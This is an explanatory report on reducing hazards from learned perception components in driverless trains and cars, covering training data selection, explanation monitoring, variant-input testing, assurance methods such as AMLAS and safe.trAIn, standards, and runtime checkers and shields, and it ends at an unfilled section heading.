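# Training data selection, explanation monitoring and variant-input comparison as hazard mitigations for AI components

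## AI components, their hazards and the three methods

An AI component is one part of a larger system and learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include the software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images and the software that looks for obstacles ahead of a train. Such components do well on average but sometimes fail in ways that nobody predicted, which can be dangerous in a moving vehicle. Engineers have three methods for reducing the danger: choosing the component's training data with known hazards in mind, monitoring explanations of its outputs for signs of trouble, and comparing its outputs on altered versions of the same input. Engineers disagree about whether these methods can support a claim that the train or car is safe.

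### How a learned component differs from other safety software

Ordinary safety software starts from a written specification. For a railway interlocking, the system that keeps two trains from getting conflicting routes, the specification lists the states in which a signal may show green. A programmer writes code to match, and a tester checks the code against the list. Nobody can write such a list for detecting a person on the track, because nobody can define in pixel values what a person looks like at every distance, in every posture and in every light. Developers instead collect images, mark the people in them, and use a training procedure to adjust a neural network's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs agree with the marks.

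The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the component's specification, which is always incomplete because no developer can collect an example of every possible input. An assumption of smoothness fills the gaps: an input that lies between two training examples should get an output that lies between theirs. Some learning methods make this hard to ensure. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), which came out of the German driverless-train project safe.trAIn, contrasts machine learning with traditional software that is correct in every corner case. This overstates the reliability of traditional software, but the contrast is broadly right.

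Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), who worked on the same train, describe in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* a "semantic gap" between the function that developers intend and the function they specify. They say one cause is that developers do not set the parameters directly and usually cannot follow how the parameters produce an output. The other is that the world outside the train is too complicated to describe in full. Only the first cause is specific to machine learning. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that any automated vehicle on open roads will meet situations its developers did not foresee, however they programmed it.

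Training data determines how an AI component behaves, so changing the data can also alter behaviour that the developers did not mean to change. *D7.5* (2026), a document from the European research programme Europe's Rail, describes a detector that developers retrained on railway images. In some very hard test scenes, the generic version failed completely to find trains, scoring 0.0 on a standard detection measure, while the retrained version found them. The retrained version did slightly worse than the generic one on people, and neither version had a faulty line of code to look for.

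That last point is the main difference between these components and the ones safety engineers are used to. When a relay sticks, a wire breaks or a program crashes, the engineer looks for the part that failed. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module that fails to identify objects on the road under certain conditions, creating a dangerous situation even though all the hardware and software work as built.

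### From triggering condition to harm

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for this. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what the component can do, present even when nothing is broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the weakness into an error. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Take a train whose obstacle detector learned from very few foggy images:

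fog (triggering condition) + poor detection in fog (functional insufficiency) → the detector reports a clear track (component error) → the train approaches a person without braking (hazard) → the train hits the person (harm)

The insufficiency has no effect on a clear day, so even a year of clear days would not reveal it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes external conditions of this type as bringing existing performance limits "to the surface". Usage of the term "hazard" varies in the literature. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) use "AI hazard" for root causes such as wrong labels in the training data. In this report, such root causes are called causes, and "hazard" always means the train heading for someone with its brakes off.

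An AI component's error does not always lead to a hazard. A detector that processed ten images a second with 99% accuracy would produce 360 wrong outputs an hour, most of which would not endanger anybody. A person whom the detector misses in one image may be detected in the next, or by another sensor. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes this point about laser-based detectors: object tracking, the fusion of several sensors and motion planning all lie between the detector's mistake and dangerous behaviour. Engineers can also work backwards from a system failure to the component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) starts from a malfunction in an emergency braking system's alert and works back to the learned component using a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures could produce a given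 outcome. The analysis assumes that the camera is calibrated, firmly mounted and working normally.

Every such analysis is relative to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, gives the example of a component that inspects welds, whose domain covers a stated image brightness, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 millimetres. If a railway declares fog to be outside its train's domain, something on board has to recognise fog and stop the train. The National Academies point out that if an AI component does this, it will also make errors.

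The US road safety regulator believes roughly this happened with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* cites the regulator's description of the system as relying only on cameras. In March 2026 the regulator stepped up an investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The cars had a function that should have detected the poor visibility and warned the driver. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, this function gave no warning until immediately before impact, and the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

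### A train detector with three weaknesses

A driverless train is a good running example because the technology is close to entering service but has not yet done so. On 8 September 2026, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented a fully automated train in Berlin (Railvolution, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, 2026). The project had tested it on runs into and out of storage sidings on an open rail network (Global Railway Review, *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation*). Siemens describes approval of such technology as a later step. Driverless metros have run for years without this technology, but they run in closed tunnels (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, *RailGoerl24*, 2025) and so need no camera to look for people. An open line has level crossings and unfenced stretches.

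In a hypothetical example, an AI component processes images from a camera at the front of a regional train and draws a box around each person or obstacle. The train brakes when a box lies in its path. This detector has three weaknesses, all of kinds documented in the literature.

The detector misses people in fog because foggy images were rare in its training data. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If one image in a hundred shows fog, a detector that fails on every foggy image and succeeds on the rest still scores 99%. Railway images of people are scarce. Tagiew and colleagues found only seven open datasets with people marked in them, all relatively small. Their own dataset adds 12,205 frames, filmed on a single day in April at a test centre. It has no night recordings, and the train always moved away from the actors for safety.

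The detector also relies on a spurious cue, an input feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Many of the people whom a train camera films are track workers in bright safety vests, so a bright orange patch is a good predictor of a person in that footage, but a detector that relies on it could miss a child in a grey coat on the line. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Tagiew and colleagues filmed their actors both with and without vests, and left the faces unblurred because a detector might otherwise have learned to look for blur. Whether a cue is spurious depends on where the system will work. *Multi-band Hough Forests for Detecting Humans with Reflective Safety Clothing* (Mosberger, Leibe and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that deliberately uses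 reflective clothing, built for industrial sites where workers have to wear it. *Beyond object identification*, a study of how train drivers judge collision risk, found that drivers also use vests as a cue, but to infer that the wearer knows the railway and wants to be seen.

Finally, the detector finds a person in an image but misses the same person in a slightly darker copy that a human could hardly tell from the original. Nolte and colleagues attribute this sort of behaviour to the strong nonlinearity of neural networks, which also makes them powerful. The detector lacks robustness. If f(x) is the output for image x, the component is robust at x up to size c when f(x + δ) = f(x) for every alteration δ smaller than c.

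Clothing and lighting can combine in unexpected ways to affect whether production cars brake for pedestrians. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 models at a pedestrian dummy in the dark at 25 miles per hour (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). Two of them did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. When the dummy wore white, one of these two, a Honda, slowed by 95% on average under dim street lighting but by only 62% when the lighting was twice as bright. The third car, a Subaru, stopped in time in every run but one. The institute tested whole braking systems and does not know why two of them failed, so the results cannot be attributed to a learned component, but they do show that an engineer's intuition is a poor guide to which conditions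 are easy.

### The three methods

Training data selection takes place during development and is well suited to the fog problem. Engineers begin with the hazard, a train that approaches a person without braking, and ask which conditions in the operational design domain could cause it. They then derive requirements on the data, such as a minimum number of images of people in fog at various distances, and choose, collect, weight or remove examples until the data meets them. The National Academies recommend engineering the data to reach a separate accuracy target in each scenario, so that training cannot sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. Adding images of people without vests can also make the model rely less on vests as a cue. In practice, selection is often less systematic. In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training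 data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and one reason may be that selection rests on "grown habits" that are not properly documented.

Explanation monitoring is meant to catch a detector that relies on the vest. An attribution map is an explanation that scores how much each part of an input influenced the output, and engineers can overlay it on the camera image. If the map for a detected person is bright only on the vest, the detector has probably recognized the vest rather than the person. Engineers can look for such patterns before release. In operation, an explanation monitor can automatically raise an alarm when explanations look abnormal. Both uses assume that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the component actually used. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that explanations computed after training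 are a representation of the model's reasoning, "not the reality".

Variant-input comparison deals with the darkened image. A variant input is an altered copy of an input for which the right change in output, or the lack of one, is known in advance. For example, if the picture is darkened a little, the detector should still find the person. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and it can expose an error without anyone having to mark the correct answer in the image. Engineers can run thousands of these comparisons as tests before release. In operation, the comparison can serve as a runtime monitor, which checks the detector while the train is moving and can trigger a safe response such as slowing down. The method can also test changes other than brightness. If the detector loses a person when an engineer digitally recolours the vest, that is evidence about the spurious cue as well.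 Altered images must resemble real ones for the result to mean much. Schnitzer and colleagues, who propose changes in brightness and contrast as a stand-in for real lighting, say that developers must justify the resemblance.

### Reducing a hazard and showing that it is low enough

Suppose the new foggy images reduce the detector's misses in fog from one person in ten to one in a hundred. This mitigates the hazard by making it less likely, but whether the train is safe also depends on how often people and fog occur together on the line, whether the test images resembled the fog the train will meet, what the rest of the train does when the detector fails, and how much risk is tolerable. After the pedestrian's death, Tesla released an update to its visibility warning, which was also a mitigation but could not have supported a safety claim. Jalopnik reports that later analysis found that the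 update would have affected three of the nine crashes.

Assurance is justified confidence that a safety claim is true. Engineers set it out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some risk always remains in an open world, as Nolte and colleagues stress, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. For the most critical railway functions, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures is between one in a hundred million hours and one in a billion hours. The stricter rate is about one failure in 100,000 years. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare this with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. Accuracy is measured per output and the failure rate per hour, but no plausible conversion would bring an AI component acting alone within the tolerable rate. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that railways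 do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions.

"Enough" can also be defined by comparison with the human whom the machine replaces, or by a threshold for each condition. For the comparison, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, because hardly any such figures existed. In the threshold scheme of Schnitzer and colleagues, developers assemble a test set Dᵢ for every difficult condition i in the operational design domain, such as fog, and the component passes if its performance on each Dᵢ reaches a preset minimum vᵢ. This separates the mitigation (retraining on more fog) from the requirement that shows whether the mitigation was sufficient. The scheme does not determine the value of vᵢ or establish why a detector that passes should make a train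 safe. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts, and state that they do not claim their example metrics are sufficient evidence.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) modelled a slow freight train with three independent detection modules, each with two channels, and a voter to combine their outputs. They concluded that high confidence in the whole function is possible even with realistic errors in the learned parts. Their confidence comes from redundancy and statistics, so it would hold even if engineers knew little about what any one network had learned. All of these engineers expect a detector to make some errors, but they differ over whether trust in it should rest on evidence about the component itself, safeguards around it, or a measured record of how rarely it fails.

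## The view that evidence about the AI component can support a safety case

Some engineers would base trust mainly on evidence about the component itself. They point out that learned components fail in fairly well-known ways: annotators mislabel images, rare conditions are missing from the training data, the network relies on spurious cues, small changes in the input cause errors, and operating conditions drift away from the training data. A developer can list these weaknesses, address each one, and show that the component meets a requirement that somebody else can check.

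This approach can find faults that an average score hides, such as the train detector's weakness in fog. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn that purely statistical measures can overlook such rare but consistent failures. A developer whose list includes "too few examples of rare conditions" will test fog separately, regardless of the average score.

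Written out, the argument runs:

1. Every way in which the component could contribute to a hazard falls under some concern on the list C₁, …, Cₙ.
2. If the component meets requirement Rᵢ for every concern Cᵢ, the concerns together contribute acceptably little to the hazard.
3. The evidence shows that the component meets every Rᵢ.

The component therefore contributes acceptably little to the hazard. Engineers spend most of their effort gathering the evidence, but most of the disagreement is about whether the list is complete and the requirements are strict enough.

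### From a hazard to a requirement

The requirements are supposed to come from an analysis of the whole system. One common technique is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analyst draws a control structure, which is a diagram of the controllers, sensors, actuators and people in a system, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. The analyst then asks how each command could cause harm if it were given wrongly or not given at all. In 2023 the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, published a hazard analysis of a language-processing system. It covered 13 control structures and produced more than 100 mitigations, including selecting appropriate training data and monitoring the input data. Most machine-learning engineers would have thought of both without it, but a hazard analysis ties each measure to a particular unsafe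 outcome, which helps to settle what "appropriate" data would be.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at Qualcomm, works through the example of a car feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A learned module judges whether the car is on one. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road close to a motorway and the module wrongly judges that it is on the motorway. The driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Conventional analysis gave the module no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car.

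The engineers derive requirements from this hazard that correspond closely to the methods described earlier. The module's accuracy must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between wet and dry roads, which is a requirement on the training data. It must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres or the camera image is noisy, which a developer can check with variant inputs. In operation, the module must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds.

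Much work remains after the requirements are written, and the engineers call the example a proof of concept. They allow one false classification in ten hours of driving, and suggest a target for the whole system of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so the system can meet the target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event. Somebody would have to show that separately. The engineers propose measuring the remaining risk in tests and tightening the requirements until the risk meets the target, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

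### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for developing a machine learning component and its safety case together. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a camera component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

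Stage 1 defines what the component does in this vehicle, on which roads, and which of the vehicle's safety requirements it is responsible for. Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs that a car may acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then take account of how many signs the car will meet, how many camera frames show each sign and the distance the car needs to stop. From these they conclude that the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

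Stage 2 turns these requirements into ones that a machine-learning team can test. The detector must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. It must keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and sign obstruction and damage. This single score replaces several safety requirements and may not capture them all, so the developer has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 satisfies each one. The 95% figure needs similar care, because a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame will pass if the developer averages the figure over all signs.

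Training data selection supplies most of the evidence for stage 3, in which the developer shows that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. The data must cover every viable combination of the six conditions from stage 2. Each condition has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations before the team excludes the impossible ones. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to ensure in an open world.

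In stage 4 the team trains many candidate models, chooses the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections, and records its reasons. Stage 5 tests the chosen model on data that the development team has not used, selected to include many difficult cases such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This stage includes variant-input comparison, in which the tester adds increasing amounts of artificial fog, measured by ε, and finds the level at which the detector's score drops below 0.90 (ε = 0.5 in the illustration). If fog in normal operation stays below that level, the developer can argue that the detector is robust enough to fog.

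For some networks, a tool called DeepCert can prove that no amount of fog below a given level ε will cause a misclassification of any image in the test set. This is much stronger evidence than a sample of tests, but the proof covers only those images and the tool's model of fog. Many networks used in industry are still too large for this kind of proof.

Stage 6 covers the component's deployment in the vehicle. The on-board computer may need a compressed version of the network, so the team repeats its tests on that version. During operation, the vehicle must check that the component still meets its requirements and switch to another component or mode if it does not. An explanation monitor or a runtime comparison of variant inputs could serve as such a check. However, Paterson and colleagues do not cover explanation monitoring separately, so a developer who wanted to use it would have to develop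 the whole argument for its value.

Engineers have applied AMLAS to systems including a wildfire alert, a pedestrian emergency brake and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications show that people can write such safety cases for real components. It is harder to say whether the components are safer as a result, and Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method through case studies.

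### What standards and law require

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a specification for AI safety in cars. It extends two older standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. It also adapts the cross-industry framework in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 to cars. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while the ordinary code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262, even when both belong to the same AI system.

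Developers follow a life cycle for the dataset that covers requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance, and includes a safety analysis of the dataset itself. According to the Qualcomm engineers' summary, developers must link each safety requirement on the AI system to requirements on the dataset, in both directions. For the train detector, an assessor could then start from "detect people in fog" and find the images meant to secure it, or start from a batch of images and find the requirement they serve. In the safety analysis of the AI system, developers look for errors that could break its safety requirements, trace their causes and select measures against them, which may include new data. Skoglund and colleagues list suitable test methods, including adding noise to the inputs and using explanation techniques to look for weaknesses or biases.

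During operation, the manufacturer monitors the system, collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the safety argument. A modified AI system needs new approval before it goes back on the road. These requirements also apply when the AI is itself a safety mechanism, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by using a second network to monitor the first.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much of anything is enough, including how many foggy images a manufacturer needs. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own argument.

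In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls its approach learning assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The accompanying industry standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), was due at the end of 2024 but was still unpublished in January 2025, according to Thomas and Conrad (2025) in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. They also describe an alternative that replaces a long list of detailed objectives with three "overarching properties". The developer argues that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the system does what the specification says (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). Innocuity is especially hard to show for a learned component.

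The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. For trains, cars and aircraft, however, the Act as adopted leaves most of these requirements to each sector's own legislation, and the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

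Railways have the least guidance to draw on. Their software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI but does not cover how to use or certify it, so the safe.trAIn project had to develop its own way of arguing that a learned obstacle detector is safe.

### The list of concerns for a driverless train

The project, which ended in March 2025, used a method called the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. A concern is an underlying, AI-specific weakness that may make a system less safe. The project listed 22 concerns, including an inadequate description of the operational design domain and changes in the data over time. Experts break each relevant concern into goals and set a pass-or-fail requirement for each goal. Engineers then measure the component against these requirements, apply mitigations where it fails, and repeat until it passes.

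Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate this on a track detector, a network that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track. One concern is inaccurate labels. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track bed, the network learns from contradictory examples. Neural networks cope fairly well with random labelling errors, so the systematic ones matter most. Schnitzer and colleagues derive three goals: a sound labelling process, a measurement of how accurate the labels are and how much inaccuracy matters, and automatic detection of bad labels. Some of the resulting requirements are simple, such as that annotators pass a test on the labelling guideline. The requirement on the effect of bad labels is more elaborate:

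|PI(F_acc, D_test) − PI(F_inacc, D_test)| ≤ ε

Engineers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels (F_acc) and once on labels deliberately made worse (F_inacc). They test both versions on the same accurately labelled images (D_test) and compare their performance scores (PI), here the overlap between the predicted track and the true track divided by the total area the two cover. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, ε, the labels need more checking or correction. The test covers only the kinds of labelling error that the engineers introduce, and its result applies to the final detector only if that detector is trained in the same way. Schnitzer and colleagues give no value for ε and report no measured difference.

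Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the project was unable to show that it had dealt with another concern, the gap between synthetic and real images. They know of no publication that has done so. Railway accidents are rare, so developers who want images of them have to simulate them or alter real images. One requirement is that the detector perform about equally well on real and synthetic images, written as |PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε. The network could score equally well on both and still process them differently, so a further requirement compares the patterns of activity inside it.

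The project found usable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns, including unrepresentative data, lack of explainability and lack of robustness. One concern, that the meaning of the objects to be detected might change, did not apply, because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. Four remained open: synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, the component's uncertainty, and drift in the data. These open concerns make the result weaker than the count of 17 makes it look. Training data selection and variant-input comparison both depend on artificial images wherever real ones are scarce, so doubts about synthetic data weaken both. Corner cases and drift both require a reliable monitor during operation. Methods for detecting drift exist, but the project had not applied them to its train.

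The project also used explanations as evidence. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, describes reviews in which railway and perception experts ask whether the system does the right things for the right reasons. One measure is how far the bright part of the track detector's attribution map overlaps with the real track. Another technique tests whether a network has learned concepts that people would recognise. For the class "obstacle", the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails" received identical scores, and the project concluded that the network was responding to a context common to both. That context might be a spurious cue, which a good detection score would not have revealed. When a concept is missing, developers can retrain the network with images that contain it, so explanations can also guide data selection. But Zeller notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting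 the scores or setting thresholds.

As a worked example, the inspection company TÜV NORD assessed a version of the safety case reduced largely to its AI questions. The project also produced two specifications for AI in rail transport, which *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) presents as a basis for future standards.

### Incomplete lists and chosen thresholds

Critics object that nobody can show such a list is complete, and that experts set the thresholds by judgement. A component could therefore pass every check and still be dangerous because it has a weakness nobody listed or because a threshold was too lenient.

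Some evidence supports the worry about completeness. When developers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the design stage had missed: the system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The pedestrian emergency brake was meant for a very restricted set of conditions, yet Zeller and Schnitzer judge that its safety argument was huge and its completeness still unclear. The safe.trAIn engineers left deliberate attacks on the camera images out of their case because a risk analysis had rated them as very unlikely. That rating may well be right, but it is a judgement about attackers that no test of the network could confirm.

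The project's overall target is a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss at most one in a hundred of the people or heavy obstacles it ought to detect. The engineers chose this figure so that the train would be about as good as a human driver. The method does not connect any particular threshold ε for label errors with that 1%. Schnitzer and colleagues state that dealing with every concern gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, and they warn that fixed thresholds can create false confidence.

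The method's defenders accept much of this. Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that their list is complete, but they compare it with established ways of identifying hazards, which start from known problems and add new ones as they are found. The method also includes a search for unknown weaknesses, and the detector has to perform well enough on any it finds. On thresholds, the defenders reply that judgement is unavoidable, so people with different expertise should make it together and write down their reasons. An assessor can then challenge a particular number, which is impossible if a developer only declares that the detector works well.

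The comparison with conventional engineering is a good reply to anyone who expects certainty, but it is weaker than it looks, because conventional software has a second check for an incomplete list of concerns. Testers can measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and code that no test has reached may contain behaviour that nobody specified. Thomas and Conrad point out that this check is useless for a neural network, whose code has such a simple structure that a single random input can run most of it. Unexecuted code therefore can't reveal that a concern is missing from the list.

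To narrow the gap, Thomas and Conrad suggest that developers divide the operational design domain into many small pieces, which for the train might include a level crossing in fog at dusk. Each piece would have its own requirement, training data and tests, and explanation techniques would identify which parts of the network help to meet the requirement. This would make omissions smaller and easier to spot, but it would take far more work. Even so, they expect measures on the component alone to reach an initial level of safety integrity at best, which they consider too low for most safety-critical applications.

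## The view that safety must rest on safeguards outside the AI component

If measures on an AI component can reach only a low level of safety integrity, engineers can rely on other parts of the system for safety instead. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this in detail in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They describe a spectrum of safety cases, from those that rely fully on the AI component behaving well to those that rely only on simpler parts that engineers can verify conventionally. They want to rely on the AI component as little as they can.

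### Why an opaque component cannot carry the claim

The argument starts from how engineers justify confidence in conventional software. Catastrophic failures on an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and nobody can run a test long enough to observe such a rate. Engineers therefore also examine the design, from the requirements down to the code. If this makes them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, a feasible amount of failure-free testing can then support a strong claim, because it adds to what they already understand about the software.

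Engineers have nothing comparable to examine in a neural network's learned parameters. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this falls some way short of the understanding needed for assurance. Even if the network is excellent, the engineers have no prior confidence for their tests to build on, so they cannot justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

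The methods Bloomfield and Rushby propose closely resemble those engineers developed for a similar problem, the use of bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems. The main idea is to check the component while it operates. Such a check only has to establish that a property holds in the system's current circumstances, whereas verification in advance has to show that it holds in all circumstances.

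### Proposer, checker and fallback

The basic architecture has three steps:

1. The AI function proposes something, such as a detected signal or a steering command.
2. A simpler checker compares the proposal with a written safety rule and accepts or rejects it.
3. After a rejection, a fallback brings the system to a safe state, for example by stopping it.

The safety case then has to show that the rule is strict enough to prevent the hazard, that the checker applies it correctly, and that the fallback works in time. It doesn't have to show how well the AI function performs. As long as the checker and the fallback are independent of the AI function, a developer can retrain the network without revising the critical part of the argument.

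A drone that must stay inside a marked block of airspace suits this architecture well. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone crosses the boundary. Poor flying by the AI pilot is acceptable inside the block. The arrangement works because the conventional systems need to know only the drone's position, which they determine independently of the AI pilot.

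A checker without its own source of facts is much weaker. Suppose a self-driving car's checker confirms that each planned manoeuvre keeps a safe distance from every pedestrian on the car's internal map. If the AI perception system left a pedestrian off the map, the checker can approve a manoeuvre that goes too close to that person. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system unassurable, however carefully engineers have verified the checker's code. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) states that the guarantees of "shields", which are checkers that block or correct an AI system's actions, likewise depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

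Designers can also layer several systems, as nuclear engineers do. In a nuclear plant, the control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system steps in if the reactor nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if it crosses a safety limit. Only the shutdown system is relied on to guarantee safety. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. For a self-driving car, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a primary AI system, a second AI system that concentrates on safety, and a conventionally engineered emergency backup.

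### A certificate checker for railway signs

The German research project KI-LOK built such safeguards for a train in a shunting yard. The train has to distinguish three signs that each show a pair of similar shapes and differ only in the angle of those shapes. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. Mistaking another sign for Sh1 could send the train onto an occupied track.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, had a neural network find the signs and submit a "certificate" for each one. The certificate contains the camera image, the type of sign the network reports and the box it has drawn around it. The checker cuts out the box, converts it to shades of grey and traces the outlines in it with standard image-processing routines. It accepts the certificate if it finds two separate outlines of similar area and similar angle, of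 a plausible size, for which

|σ − a| ≤ 18°

where σ is the measured angle of each outline and a is the angle expected for that sign: 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7. The checker has no camera of its own and does not have to find the sign. It only confirms what the network has found, which is a much easier task and one that engineers can write down as a rule.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs. The checker reduced false detections from between 3,545 and 5,944 per network to between zero and three. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds. But the checker also rejected some correct detections, so the share of signs found fell from 52–61% to 47–52%.

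The networks had missed at least 39% of the signs before the checker rejected anything, and the checker cannot recover a sign that the networks did not detect. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other safeguards. They had also not yet verified that their prototype applies its rules correctly, though the architecture requires this verification.

### Testing the safeguards together

One of those other safeguards came from a mathematical model of the yard. The project's engineers wrote it in B, a formal language based on logic and set theory that lets them prove a system never enters a forbidden state. Railways have long used B. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) cites a field demonstration by Thales in which a B model ran live and controlled real trains. The KI-LOK engineers had verified that their train's steering system was safe, but only by assuming that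 its perception was perfect.

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, replaced that assumption with the real network. At each step of a simulation, they gave the network a frame from videos of the route, chosen to match the train's position and the state of the signals. They also added a shield based on a map of the yard. The shield ignores any signal reported where the map has none, and stops the train if the network reports nothing where the map has a signal. They ran 500 simulations for each combination of safeguards.

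| Safeguards | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs with no dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Certificate checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Map-based shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |
| Both, with stop signs exempt from the checker | 247.0 | 80.4% |

The perfect score without safeguards is meaningless, because the network kept reporting stop signs that were not there and the train hardly moved. Surprisingly, adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by replaying individual runs. The network correctly read a signal that allowed the train to pass, and the signal then changed to stop. The network read that correctly too, but the checker wrongly rejected the reading, so the shield no longer applied and the train ran past the signal.

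The checker's designers had concentrated on false detections. Rejecting a false permission to proceed keeps the train safe, but rejecting a genuine stop sign puts it in danger. When Gruteser and colleagues exempted stop signs from the checker, the result returned to about the level of the shield alone, and with 500 runs each, the remaining gap could be chance. A simple, fast checker with almost no false acceptances can therefore still add danger if nobody has worked out what the train will do after each kind of rejection.

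Even the best arrangement that let the train move led to a dangerous situation in about one run in six, far too often for a railway. The neural network was poor, and the simulation used sampled images instead of real train rides. The experiment supports the method of analysis better than it supports these safeguards. The formal model defined danger precisely enough for the engineers to discover that two sensible safeguards worked badly together.

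### Monitors generated from formal rules

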